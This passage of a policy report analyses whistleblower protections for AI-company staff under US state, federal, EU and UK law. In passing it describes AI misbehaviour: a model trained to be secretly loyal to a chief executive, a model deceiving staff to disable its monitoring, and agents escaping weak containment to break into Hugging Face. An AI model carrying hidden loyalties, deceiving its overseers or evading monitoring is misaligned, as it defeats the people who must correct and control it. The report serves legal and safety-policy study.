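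The study does not prove that reporting prevents trouble. Well-run companies may both encourage reports and give people fewer reasons to sue, and the data came from a business that benefits from the finding. Most of the reports concerned ordinary matters such as theft and harassment. An AI company may receive so few reports about catastrophic risks that it can learn almost nothing from the count alone. It would learn more by comparing the count with its staff survey. If reports fall while more employees say they would feel safe making one, there are probably fewer problems, but if both fall, employees are probably keeping quiet.

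### A report that accuses the chief executive

Suppose a data engineer finds training examples that would make the company's model secretly loyal to the chief executive, and reports them.

Under OpenAI's policy, this could count as misconduct, as self-dealing or an intentional breach of safety policy, so it should lead to a proper investigation. Compliance would check for conflicts of interest before assigning the case and might notify the audit committee. But the investigator has to agree the outcome with "the appropriate manager", and the policy does not name one for the chief executive. Under Anthropic's 2025 process, complaints about the Responsible Scaling Officer were to go to the president, who is the chief executive's sister. Anthropic has since added channels and told the institute that directors can receive reports, which would be a better route. It still scores 0 in the index for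 a separate channel for complaints about executives.

A safer procedure would take the case away from management at the start:

1. The reporting form asks whether the report concerns a senior executive. If it does, the platform sends it only to an independent director and an outside law firm that the independent directors have chosen. Staff who administer the platform cannot open it.
2. Before anyone questions the chief executive, the director has the training data, access logs and model versions copied to a place that the executive's staff cannot reach.
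3. Outside technical experts read the training data and test the model. The engineer should tell them whom the model seems to favour, because auditors in the experiment on secret loyalties found nothing without that name.
4. The director looks for other reports that might concern the same project, such as a lawyer's worry about a contract that forbids independent testing.
5. The chief executive sees the allegations and answers them before the board decides anything.
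6. For at least a year, independent directors must approve any decision about the engineer's job, pay or equity.

A company can test the first step by filing a dummy report that names the chief executive and checking who opens it.

Internal channels that rely on the board don't work if the directors are loyal to the chief executive or can easily be replaced. The company should tell employees that they may go to an outside authority at any time without informing the company, as OpenAI does in its policy. Employees who doubt the directors need to know this before they report internally, because an internal report could warn the chief executive and leave time to destroy the evidence.

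## State and European laws in force

Federal law does little to protect AI employees who report outside their company unless the report concerns fraud, so whether the company may punish them depends largely on where they work. California has the most detailed rules. New York protects a wider group of people, and European laws cover staff in offices such as Google DeepMind's in London.

### California's general whistleblower law

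Section 1102.5 of the California Labor Code protects employees in every industry who report a violation of law. They need only reasonable cause to believe that a violation occurred, so they are protected even if that belief turns out to be wrong. They can report to a government or law enforcement agency, to a supervisor, or to a colleague with authority to investigate or correct the problem. The section also protects employees who refuse to take part in illegal activity.

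California Labor Code section 1102.5 applies even when reporting problems is part of the employee's job, so it can protect a tester who reports a violation as part of routine work. In *People ex rel. Garcia-Brower v. Kolla's* (2023), the California Supreme Court held that a report can be protected even if the recipient already knew about the violation. An employee who suffers retaliation can sue for damages and legal fees, and the employer also faces a civil penalty of up to $10,000.

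The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* identifies two gaps that matter for AI. The section does not cover contractors, whom AI companies often hire to test models, or dangers that break no law. It also makes an exception for trade secrets, so a company could argue that an employee who handed over model details disclosed more than the law protects. The federal trade-secret immunity protects some of these disclosures.

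### What SB 53 adds

SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. It imposes transparency duties on frontier developers and adds sections 1107 to 1107.2 to the Labor Code. These sections protect some of the developers' employees when they report a catastrophic risk, even if nobody has broken a law.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) limits this extra protection to covered employees, meaning those "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". The Labor Code lists four kinds of incident:

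- Someone accesses, changes or steals a model's weights without authorisation, causing death, injury or property loss.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, and someone dies or suffers bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

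Safety testers probably qualify. LawAI thinks the definition could cover only a small safety team or a large share of a company's staff, including anyone who works on information security. A data engineer who finds strange training examples could not be sure of being covered.

Covered employees may report a breach of the transparency duties or a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk. A risk is catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or certain serious crimes without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. The definition excludes lawful activity of the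 federal government.

Section 1107.2 adds that a fall in the value of equity does not count as property loss. That term appears only in the chapter's definitions, so the text supports a narrow reading, in which a fall in share prices does not count towards the $1 billion threshold. The San Francisco Public Press, which investigated the law's drafting in December 2025, reads the section more broadly, as a limit on what a whistleblower can sue to recover.

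California's AI law protects reports to the Attorney General, a federal authority, the employee's superiors, and other covered employees with authority to look into the problem. Luskin (2025) objects in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* that the law does not specify which Attorney General it means or whether a member of Congress is a federal authority. The ambiguity about the Attorney General matters little, because the US Attorney General is a federal authority anyway. But a whistleblower who reported only to a member of Congress could lose their case if a court decided that the member was not a federal authority.

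SB 53's list of recipients for protected disclosures does not include journalists or outside evaluators, so the law would not clearly have protected the OpenAI researcher who says he lost his job over his communication with an evaluator.

Covered employees may also call the Attorney General's whistleblower hotline. LawAI criticises the law for not guaranteeing confidentiality outside the company. However, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) notes that officials must keep a hotline caller's identity confidential during their initial review. SB 53 also exempts covered employees' reports from the state's public records law.

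A frontier developer may not adopt or enforce a contract or policy that prevents covered employees from making these reports. It also may not enter into a contract that prevents them from making a disclosure protected by section 1102.5. A clause requiring covered employees to get the company's consent before telling the Attorney General about a catastrophic risk would therefore be illegal. A clause that only stops former staff from criticising the company in public might be legal. Developers must tell covered employees about their rights, through workplace notices or an annual written notice.

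**Internal channels.** A large frontier developer, one whose corporate group had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, must let covered employees report anonymously inside the company. It must send the whistleblower monthly updates on the investigation and any action taken. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except those accused in a report.

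This keeps an accused chief executive from receiving the quarterly report, but the law does not specify who should investigate or expressly forbid managers to look for the whistleblower. LawAI also found that employees may use the channel if they believe in good faith that there is a danger, but the ban on retaliation protects them only if they also have reasonable cause. Someone with an honest suspicion but little evidence could use the channel properly, lose their anonymity and have no claim under SB 53.

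**Court orders.** An employee can ask a court for a temporary order while the case continues, for example to block a dismissal. The court must grant appropriate relief if there is reasonable cause to believe that a violation occurred, and it must consider whether retaliation would frighten other covered employees. An appeal by the company does not suspend the order. California's general law already allowed similar orders, and SB 53 extends them to reports of catastrophic risk. An employee whose shares vest every few months might gain more from keeping the job during a long lawsuit than from damages at the end.

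SB 53 lets a court award legal fees to an employee who wins. Luskin complains that the law does not mention back pay or compensation. The law firm Greenberg Traurig nevertheless warns employers in *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* that covered employees may sue for damages.

### How a company's silence becomes reportable

Frontier developers must report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Missing either deadline breaks the law, so section 1102.5 protects any employee who reports the violation, whether or not they are a covered employee.

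Suppose staff discover on 1 June that a model has been deceiving them to disable its monitoring, in a way that shows a much higher catastrophic risk. The company must tell the office by 16 June. On 17 June, an engineer on an unrelated team who has good reason to believe the company missed the deadline can report the breach, and will have to describe the incident to do so.

The engineer may find it hard to tell whether the company has reported, because incident reports are exempt from the public records law, but reasonable cause to believe it has not is enough. LawAI expects this to encourage companies to tell staff when they have filed a report, since otherwise employees may contact the Attorney General needlessly.

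The duty has a serious weakness, because most kinds of critical safety incident require someone to have suffered harm. The break-in at Hugging Face, the best-known AI safety incident of 2026, may not have triggered the 15-day deadline. No injuries have been reported, and the break-in would count as catastrophic harm only if the damage exceeded $1 billion. It might qualify as deception, but lawyers could dispute whether it showed a materially higher catastrophic risk.

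The other transparency duties give employees more to report. A large developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, follow it, and summarise its risk assessments when it releases a model. It must also regularly send the state summaries of any risk assessments of models it uses internally. It may not make materially false or misleading statements about any of this, though reasonable statements made in good faith are exempt.

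A dispute over OpenAI's framework shows how an employee might use these rules. In May 2026 the company published a document promising to give each new model a risk tier in four categories, including loss of control. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Nolan and Forlini, 2026) reports an allegation by a nonprofit, the Midas Project, that OpenAI then released three models without publishing any tiers. OpenAI told Nolan and Forlini it was confident that it had complied with SB 53. The tiers are missing from the published documents, but only an insider would know whether anyone had assigned them.

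### From SB 1047 to the final text

SB 53 replaced a more ambitious bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024. State senator Scott Wiener introduced both bills. According to the Public Press, SB 1047 would have protected contractors, advisers and board members as well as employees. After the veto, Newsom commissioned a report from AI experts, who recommended in June 2025 that the law also protect contractors and third parties.

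An earlier version of SB 53 came close to this. The March 2025 draft covered all employees and corporate officers, along with contractors and unpaid advisers "involved with assessing, managing, or addressing" critical risks. In July, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* announced that the transparency duties had been added. Amendments made between 2 and 5 September removed the contractors and limited the new protections to covered employees. The definition of a covered employee uses almost the same words as the earlier test for contractors.

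However, some changes made the law broader. The final law lowered the threshold for a catastrophe from more than 100 deaths or serious injuries in the March draft to more than 50. The draft let employees report only critical risks and false or misleading statements about them, whereas the final law covers any breach of the transparency duties. The final law also added supervisors to the people who can receive reports. It is narrower on cyberattacks, counting only those without meaningful human oversight, whereas the draft counted any that met the damage threshold.

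The Assembly committee described the amendments as a response to opponents' concerns. The amendments also cut the maximum fine for breaking the transparency rules from $10 million to $1 million and dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030. Wiener told the Public Press that he could not recall the details of the late changes.

Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, a youth-led group that sponsored the bill, said that companies feared for their trade secrets and reputations, and that wider protection would let more people misuse it. Trade secrets are a weak reason for excluding most employees, since the law protects only reports to officials and to people inside the company. The concern about misuse is more persuasive, because a protected report can make it harder to dismiss someone for poor work, and this would happen more often if everyone at the company could make one.

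### Gains and criticisms

LawAI calls SB 53's whistleblower protections a partial success. Their main gain is that employees can now legally report many more safety problems. Any employee of a large frontier developer can tell the authorities that the company misdescribed its tests or ignored its framework.

The size of this gain depends on how much a company's framework demands. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, told Nolan and Forlini that for companies it is "totally up to them to choose what the rules are". If a company promises little, its employees have little to report, and the company has a legal reason to promise less. For dangers the framework does not address, employees have to rely on the catastrophic-risk provision, where LawAI's criticisms are strongest.

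The threshold for a catastrophic risk is very high. An employee's belief that a model could kill 40 people does not meet it, nor does a belief that the model could kill hundreds in separate incidents or that a person could use it to direct a cyberattack of any size. LawAI calls the 50-person threshold unprecedented. The Public Press found that federal whistleblower laws for aviation, motor vehicles and railways cover more workers and more kinds of hazard. An employee who notices a danger early will often be unable to estimate the damage, and an honest estimate may fall below the threshold.

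Excluding contractors is just as hard to defend, because they may be the ones who discover a dangerous capability. LawAI thinks a court might treat some long-term, full-time contractors as employees, but that is too uncertain for a contractor to risk a career on. It also points out that outside evaluators have no protection for reporting or for helping a government investigation.

The $10,000 penalty for retaliation is 1% of the maximum fine for breaking the transparency rules. A company with $500 million in annual revenue takes in $10,000 about every 11 minutes. LawAI accepts that a lawsuit could deter companies more, since the employee could win damages and a court order.

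SB 53 protects covered employees who report a foreseeable risk, even if no harm has occurred. The Public Press repeats a common criticism when it lists the law as giving no protection before harm occurs, apparently because most critical safety incidents involve death or injury. This overstates the law's limits, because those incidents determine which jobs qualify and what the company must report.

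### The first year under SB 53

SB 53 names no companies, and developers often keep their computing use secret. In January 2026, LawAI could identify only OpenAI and xAI as publicly known frontier developers, and only OpenAI as a large one. That list is now out of date, since *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (Chip Dispatch, 2026) names both OpenAI and Anthropic among the companies that will have to register under New York's new AI law, which uses the same computing and revenue thresholds. Google and Meta easily pass the revenue threshold and very probably pass the computing threshold.

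As of early December 2026, no lawsuit alleging retaliation under section 1107.1 is publicly known. Employees may have complained confidentially, or companies may have settled. From 2027, the Attorney General must publish anonymised information about covered employees' reports each year, which should give the first indication of how many people use the law.

California has, however, sued OpenAI. The November lawsuit alleges that the company misled and endangered the public by testing advanced models without adequate safeguards, according to the California Department of Justice's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026). *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the state also accuses OpenAI of obstructing state investigations and withholding "the full universe of incidents known to the company". The state says OpenAI answered its subpoenas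 mostly with public information, blog posts and redacted messages. Johnson's article mentions no claim under SB 53, and no court has ruled on the allegations.

If the allegations are true, OpenAI employees know about incidents that the state has been unable to uncover with its legal powers. Section 1102.5 protects employees who give information to a public body conducting an investigation if they reasonably believe the information reveals a violation of law.

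### New York

Section 740 of New York's Labor Law, broadened in 2022, is in most respects the better law for employees of AI companies. It covers current and former employees in every industry, as well as individual independent contractors. They may report a violation of law or a "substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety". The law sets no minimum number of deaths and does not limit protection to particular jobs.

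Whistleblowers may report to a supervisor or to a public body, including Congress, the state legislature, courts, regulators and the police. Before going to a public body, they must normally make a good-faith effort to tell their employer. They can skip this step if, for example, the danger is serious and imminent, or they reasonably believe that the supervisor would destroy evidence or already knows about the problem and will do nothing. An employee with little legal knowledge could easily get these rules wrong. California, by contrast, lets people go straight to the authorities.

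The law forbids dismissal, threats and other retaliation against whistleblowers, including attempts to harm a former employee's job prospects. A whistleblower has two years to sue and can win reinstatement, lost pay and legal fees. The court can add a civil penalty of up to $10,000, and punitive damages if the retaliation was wilful or malicious.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Public Press reports that it relies on existing state law to protect whistleblowers. According to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026), the act's definition of catastrophic risk closely follows California's, but companies must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. Once the act takes effect, an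 employee will be able to report a missed deadline under section 740 of the state's Labor Law. Companies face fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Chip Dispatch.

New York has also made it easier for insiders to report concerns. In September 2026, the state's attorney general urged AI workers to report unsafe or illegal practices through a secure portal that accepts anonymous complaints, according to *New York urges AI workers to report unsafe or illegal development practices* (2026). In November, EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reported that the office was setting up a team to enforce the RAISE Act. A specialist team should be better able to assess technical complaints.

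### Illinois

Illinois followed on 6 July 2026, when Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, according to WGLT's *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026). The act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0538* copies California's definition of a covered employee almost word for word.

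The narrow definition should do less harm in Illinois. According to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*, the act also amends the state's general Whistleblower Act to forbid retaliation against people who report violations of the new law in good faith. Since 2025, the Whistleblower Act has also protected employees who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. Few people who train frontier models are likely to work in Illinois, so the act may matter more as an example to other states.

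### Whether federal action has displaced state law

On 11 December 2025, President Donald Trump signed an executive order directing the US Attorney General to sue to overturn state AI regulations. In the order, he also threatened to withhold broadband funding from states that did not comply, according to the Public Press. But an executive order cannot itself repeal a state law, and no court is known to have struck down any of the protections described here.

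States have continued to legislate and enforce. When Pritzker signed the Illinois law, he said that Congress and the president had been unwilling to pass similar legislation (Daily Herald). *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman, Chen et al., November 2026) treated SB 53 as a working law whose details California was still settling, and as a model for New York and Illinois.

Congress could override these laws, and some pending proposals would do so in part. SB 53 is more exposed than California's section 1102.5 because it regulates AI specifically and, by its own terms, gives way to federal law. It also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal agency. Section 1102.5 and New York's section 740 are ordinary employment laws, so a federal ban on state AI regulation would be less likely to affect them.

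### The European Union

The EU's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 covers far more people than any of the American laws. It protects employees, contractors, suppliers' staff, volunteers, trainees, job applicants, shareholders and former workers who learned of a breach through their work. It also protects colleagues and relatives who might suffer retaliation, such as a whistleblower's spouse who also works in AI.

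Since 2 August 2026, the EU's whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act. The act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, keep the models secure and report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. An employee can therefore report many dangers as breaches of these duties. The directive also covers conduct that defeats the purpose of a rule without technically breaking it, breaches that are very likely to happen and attempts to conceal breaches. It does not protect reports of dangers unconnected to any EU rule.

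Whistleblowers may report inside the company or go straight to an authority. Companies with 50 or more workers must have an internal channel, acknowledge a report within seven days and respond within three months. People who report to the AI Office receive the same protection as those who report to a national authority. In November 2025, the office opened an online tool that lets people report anonymously in any official EU language and answer follow-up questions.

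Unlike SB 53, the directive protects people who go public if an authority has failed to act in time, if they reasonably believe that the public is in imminent danger, or if they expect an authority to ignore them or retaliate against them.

The directive forbids every form of retaliation, including blacklisting and damage to someone's reputation. Employees do not violate a confidentiality agreement if they reasonably believed the disclosure was necessary to reveal a breach covered by the directive, and no contract can waive this protection. Whistleblowers must have access to interim relief and full compensation.

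The directive binds governments, not companies, so a whistleblower has to rely on the national law that implements it. Several countries passed those laws late, and in March 2025 the EU's Court of Justice fined five of them, including Germany. An engineer in San Francisco can send a report to the AI Office, but would probably struggle to enforce European protection against an American employer.

### The United Kingdom

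The EU directive does not cover Google DeepMind's staff in London. They rely on the Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998, which added whistleblower protection to the Employment Rights Act 1996. This protection covers employees, agency staff and some contractors from their first day at work, but generally not volunteers or people who are truly self-employed.

A worker may report a crime, a breach of a legal obligation, a danger to anyone's health or safety, environmental damage, or a deliberate attempt to conceal any of these. The worker must reasonably believe that the information tends to show one of these problems and that reporting it is in the public interest. The danger does not have to be illegal or threaten more than one person, and it can arise anywhere in the world. A DeepMind researcher who reasonably believed that a model would help someone make a poison could therefore report it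 without considering whether it might kill 50 people. An objection to the company's military contracts would qualify only if it pointed to a crime, a danger or another of these problems.

UK law sets stricter conditions for protection the further a report goes from the company. Reports to the employer or a lawyer qualify most easily. To report to a "prescribed person", usually a regulator, the worker must believe that the information is substantially true and falls within that regulator's responsibilities. Members of Parliament are also prescribed persons. Because the UK has relied mainly on existing regulators instead of a specific law for frontier AI, it may be hard to tell which regulator is responsible for a dangerous model. The AI Security Institute has the expertise, but it is not a regulator and may not be a prescribed person.

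Someone who goes to a journalist must meet further conditions: they must not act for personal gain, and the disclosure must be reasonable in the circumstances. Unless the matter is exceptionally serious, they must also have already reported it, or fear retaliation or the destruction of evidence. A disclosure that is itself a crime, for example under the Official Secrets Act, is not protected, which could affect staff who work on government contracts.

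The act forbids dismissal and any other detriment, including mistreatment by colleagues. An employment tribunal can award uncapped compensation, which matters for people with valuable shares. Within seven days of dismissal, an employee can ask the tribunal to continue their contract and pay until the hearing. Other claims traditionally had to be filed within about three months. The Employment Rights Act 2025 provides for extending this to six, so anyone considering a claim would need to check which deadline applies.

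### The laws compared

| Law | Whom it protects | What they may report | To whom | What it forbids | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, section 1102.5 | Employees in any industry | Violations of law | Government agencies, supervisors, colleagues who can investigate | Retaliation; rules that prevent reports | Damages, court orders, legal fees; penalty of up to $10,000 |
| California, SB 53 | Covered employees of frontier developers | Catastrophic risks; breaches of the transparency duties | Attorney General, federal authorities, superiors, covered colleagues who can investigate | Retaliation; policies and contracts that prevent reports | Court orders and legal fees; does not spell out damages |
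| New York, section 740 | Employees, former employees, individual contractors | Violations of law; substantial and specific dangers | Supervisors; public bodies, normally after telling the employer | Dismissal, threats, harm to future job prospects | Reinstatement, lost pay, legal fees; penalty of up to $10,000; sometimes punitive damages |
| Illinois, AI provisions from January 2027 | Covered employees; other employees under the general Whistleblower Act | Violations of law, including the new AI act; substantial and specific dangers | Government agencies, supervisors | Retaliation | Reinstatement, back pay, legal fees under the general act |
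| EU, Whistleblower Directive | Workers, contractors, volunteers, applicants, shareholders, former workers; some relatives and colleagues | Breaches of the AI Act and other listed EU laws | The company, national authorities, the AI Office; the public in some cases | All retaliation; contracts that waive protection | Interim relief and full compensation, through national law |
| UK, Public Interest Disclosure Act | Employees, agency staff, some contractors | Crimes, breaches of legal duties, dangers to health or safety, environmental damage, cover-ups | The employer, lawyers, regulators, MPs; others in some cases | Dismissal and any other detriment; contracts that prevent protected reports | Compensation without a limit; interim relief after dismissal |

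## Bills before the US Congress

Most states do not protect an engineer who reports a dangerous AI model if the company broke no law. The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (S. 1792) would protect employees who report danger in every state. Congress has not passed it. The broader AI safety bills drafted in 2026 give whistleblowers less protection or none.

### What an employee could report under S. 1792

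The bill covers reports of an "AI security vulnerability" or an "AI violation". An AI security vulnerability is any lapse in security that could let someone acquire state-of-the-art AI technology, by theft or other means. An employee could therefore report badly protected model weights before anyone had stolen them. But the definition is about people getting hold of the technology, so it would probably not cover the weak containment that let OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face. An employee who reported that would have to show that it was an AI violation, which the bill defines as either of the following:

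- a violation of federal law, including regulations, that relates to the development, deployment or use of AI or happens in the course of it;
- a "failure to appropriately respond" to a substantial and specific danger that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security.

The employee needs only a reasonable belief that the conduct fits one of these definitions. The bill sets no minimum number of deaths, unlike SB 53, and no computing power threshold. It applies to almost any business that uses AI, not counting AI embedded in common products such as word processors.

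Sayidali and colleagues say that courts have applied the "substantial and specific danger" standard to federal employees for decades without requiring a catastrophe. The words "failure to appropriately respond" are new to federal whistleblower law. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, a set of proposed amendments, recommend deleting them. They argue that the words would require a whistleblower to establish an inadequate response as well as a danger, that nobody knows what "appropriately" means, and that a company could cite any response, however cosmetic, as a defence.

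The reasonable-belief standard partly answers the first criticism, because an employee who was wrong about the company's response could still have a claim. A worse problem is that the bill, read literally, could leave an employee's first internal warning about a danger unprotected, because the company has had no chance to respond and so there is no failure to report yet. Companies and lawmakers both want employees to give such warnings early.

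### Who is covered and whom they may tell

S. 1792 protects current and former employees and independent contractors, and treats whoever pays them for their work as their employer. They may report misconduct to the US Attorney General, a regulator or law enforcement agency, any member or committee of Congress, a supervisor, or a colleague who they reasonably believe can investigate or stop it. The bill does not list journalists or outside evaluators. It might not cover reports to an independent director either, since it refers to individuals "working for the employer".

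The bill would help somewhat against an insider power grab. A secretly loyal model in a government department could plausibly endanger national security, which New York's law does not mention. Deceiving the department about the model might also break federal law. But an executive who uses AI only to escape the control of the company's board might threaten neither the public nor national security. If the executive has allies in the administration, it matters a great deal that the employee could go to any member of Congress, including one in the opposition.

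### From complaint to remedy

The bill forbids dismissal, demotion, suspension, threats, blacklisting, harassment and any other discrimination because of a protected report, including after the person has left. Someone who suffers any of these would proceed as follows:

1. Complain to the Labor Department. The bill borrows the procedure of the whistleblower law for airline workers, which allows 90 days to complain. The department notifies the employer and everyone else named in the complaint.
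2. Wait for a decision under the airline law's rules of proof, which are relatively favourable to employees.
3. If the department has not issued a final decision within 180 days, and the employee did not cause the delay in bad faith, sue in federal court. Either side can have a jury.

A whistleblower who wins gets their job back with the same seniority, double back pay with interest, and compensation that includes legal costs. The department or court can add any other appropriate remedy.

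The bill gives an employee up to six years to sue, or three years from learning the key facts, but never more than ten years. The employee must first complain to the department within 90 days, so someone relying on the longer limits could miss this earlier deadline.

Under the bill, no contract or company policy could waive these rights, and no company could force an employee into arbitration or mediation before they seek relief. The bill does not require companies to set up a reporting channel or tell staff about their rights, as SB 53 does for some employees.

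### The amendment to the defence bill

In June 2026 Senators Chuck Grassley, a Republican, and Chris Coons, a Democrat, proposed adding nearly identical protections to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill. Congress treats it as a bill it has to pass, so senators often attach unrelated proposals that are unlikely to get a separate vote. The defence act for 2013 set a precedent by extending whistleblower protection to employees of federal contractors.

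S. 1792 already covers independent contractors, although Sayidali and colleagues say that the amendment improves on the bill by adding contractors. The amendment's advantage over S. 1792 is that it is more likely to become law.

Even so, that chance may have been small. Grassley and Coons's proposal was amendment 6115, one of more than 230 that senators submitted to the defence bill on 24 June (Congressional Record, 2026). The Senate ordered it "to lie on the table", which is routine and means only that someone could call it up later. The Armed Services Committee had already released its version of the bill on 16 June (Siegel, 2026, *Senate releases NDAA with permitting amendment*), so the amendment had to get into the bill through the full Senate or through negotiations with the House.

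The available sources do not show whether the proposal survived into the final defence bill for fiscal year 2027. The Congressional Record (2026) for 13 July shows senators still adding their names to other amendments, and in August Sayidali and colleagues still described the proposal as something Congress might pass. Employees would need to check the final text to know whether the protection exists.

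### The Great American AI Act

On 2 June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, completed a discussion draft of a much larger bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026). It would require frontier developers to publish safety frameworks, report incidents and undergo outside audits. Its whistleblower section copies much of S. 1792, including who may claim, the list of recipients and the complaint to the Labor Department, but leaves out AI security vulnerabilities.

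The section may also fail to protect people who report dangers that break no law. In *Congress Should Do Something*, first published by Lawfare, Bullock (2026) calls the section a serious defect because it protects only people who report violations of federal law. California, where most of the relevant employees live, already protects those reports, so he thinks the section adds little. Bullock works at LawAI, has long argued for protecting reports of lawful dangers, and describes himself as "an AI safety guy".

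The draft's wording is less clear than his criticism suggests. Besides AI violations, the draft covers "any other lawful disclosure or protected conduct" under the statute for federal employees, which protects reports of substantial and specific dangers. A whistleblower could argue that the draft extends this protection to AI companies, but the company could answer that a private employee cannot make a disclosure under a statute written for civil servants. A few extra words in the draft would avoid years of litigation, and Bullock reports that Trahan's office had signalled it might be willing to fix the problem.

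### The FRONTIER Act

When Obernolte and Trahan introduced the core of their draft as the FRONTIER Act on 23 July, with four cosponsors, they dropped the whistleblower section. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an analysis from the Canary Institute, which is advising the sponsors on corrections, calls the omission odd. The bill would create a confidential way for any member of the public to report incidents to the Commerce Department, but it would not protect employees who used it. Obernolte may regard the matter as covered, since he also sponsors the House version of S. 1792.

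The omission matters because the FRONTIER Act would depend heavily on insiders. Companies would have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, and most kinds of incident would count even if nobody was harmed. The Commerce Department could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. But according to the institute, the bill would not give the department power to demand documents or issue subpoenas. If a company hid an incident, officials might learn of it only from an employee.

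California's general whistleblower law would protect an employee who reported a missed 72-hour deadline, so the institute's claim that employees who report "can't keep their job afterward" is too broad. An employee in a state without a similar law might not be protected.

### The bill circulated by Anthropic

In October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the draft would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. Independent evaluators, whom the companies could pay, would have to report such a risk to the Commerce Department within 72 hours of finishing their assessment.

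Whether the draft protects whistleblowers is unconfirmed. The provisions that Bot Mutiny describes concern evaluators and the government's power to block models. Evaluators would not replace protected employees, because they visit only periodically and see what a company shows them.

*Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) finds the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, but the FRONTIER Act sets no standard on whistleblowing, so the draft cannot be weaker on that point. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic said it would revise the draft after safety advocates objected. Anthropic confirmed to reporters that the draft reflects policies it has advocated since June, so a whistleblower section in the revised version would help show how the company regards its own staff's right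 to report.

### How the proposals compare

| Proposal | Protects reports of lawful dangers? | Who could claim | Effect on state AI laws | Latest known position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S. 1792 and its House version, H.R. 3460 | Yes, if the company failed to respond appropriately | Current and former employees and independent contractors | None | Introduced in May 2025 and sent to committee |
| Senate amendment 6115 | Yes, in nearly identical terms | Employees and contractors | None reported | Submitted in June 2026; not confirmed as part of the final defence bill |
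| Great American AI Act | Unclear; Bullock reads it as no | Employees and independent contractors | Overrides laws that specifically regulate AI development, for three years | Discussion draft of June 2026 |
| FRONTIER Act | No whistleblower section | Nobody | Overrides laws on transparency, audits and incident reporting | Introduced in July 2026 |
| Anthropic's draft | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Overrides some laws | Circulated by October 2026; under revision |

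S. 1792, the U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), has made little visible progress. The Senate referred it to the Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions on 15 May 2025, according to the official record. Grassley chairs a different committee, Judiciary, so he cannot schedule a vote on it. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* records that 22 groups wrote to the labour committee's chairman in support. Almost a year after the bill's introduction, Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026) still listed both versions only as introduced.

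The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Any bill in the table that it has not passed by then will lapse, and the sponsors would have to reintroduce it in the next Congress.

### The case for a federal law

A federal law would give employees the same rights in every state, so a company could not weaken them by moving a team to another state. It would also protect contractors, whom California's laws do not cover. OnLabor's *The fight to protect AI whistleblowers* argues that S. 1792 is better than California's SB 53 because it covers more people and more kinds of reports while still protecting employers' legitimate interests.

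The other main benefit is that employees could report dangers before anyone has written a rule against them. In *Senators Coons, Grassley introduce AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Office of Senator Chris Coons, 2025), Coons says he has long worried that technology companies know much more about their products' risks than regulators and researchers do. Protecting employees is a way to narrow that gap without requiring licences or safety tests, and a company that never punishes whistleblowers has little to do to comply.

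The bill appeals to people who disagree about most AI regulation. Its six original Senate sponsors are three Republicans and three Democrats. LawAI notes that Obernolte, who sponsors the House version, was also the main force behind a 2025 attempt to override state AI laws. Bullock, who wants stricter regulation, said in *A Right to Warn*, a June 2025 Lawfare podcast episode, that the bill's worst fault was that it might not go far enough.

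### Objections to a federal law

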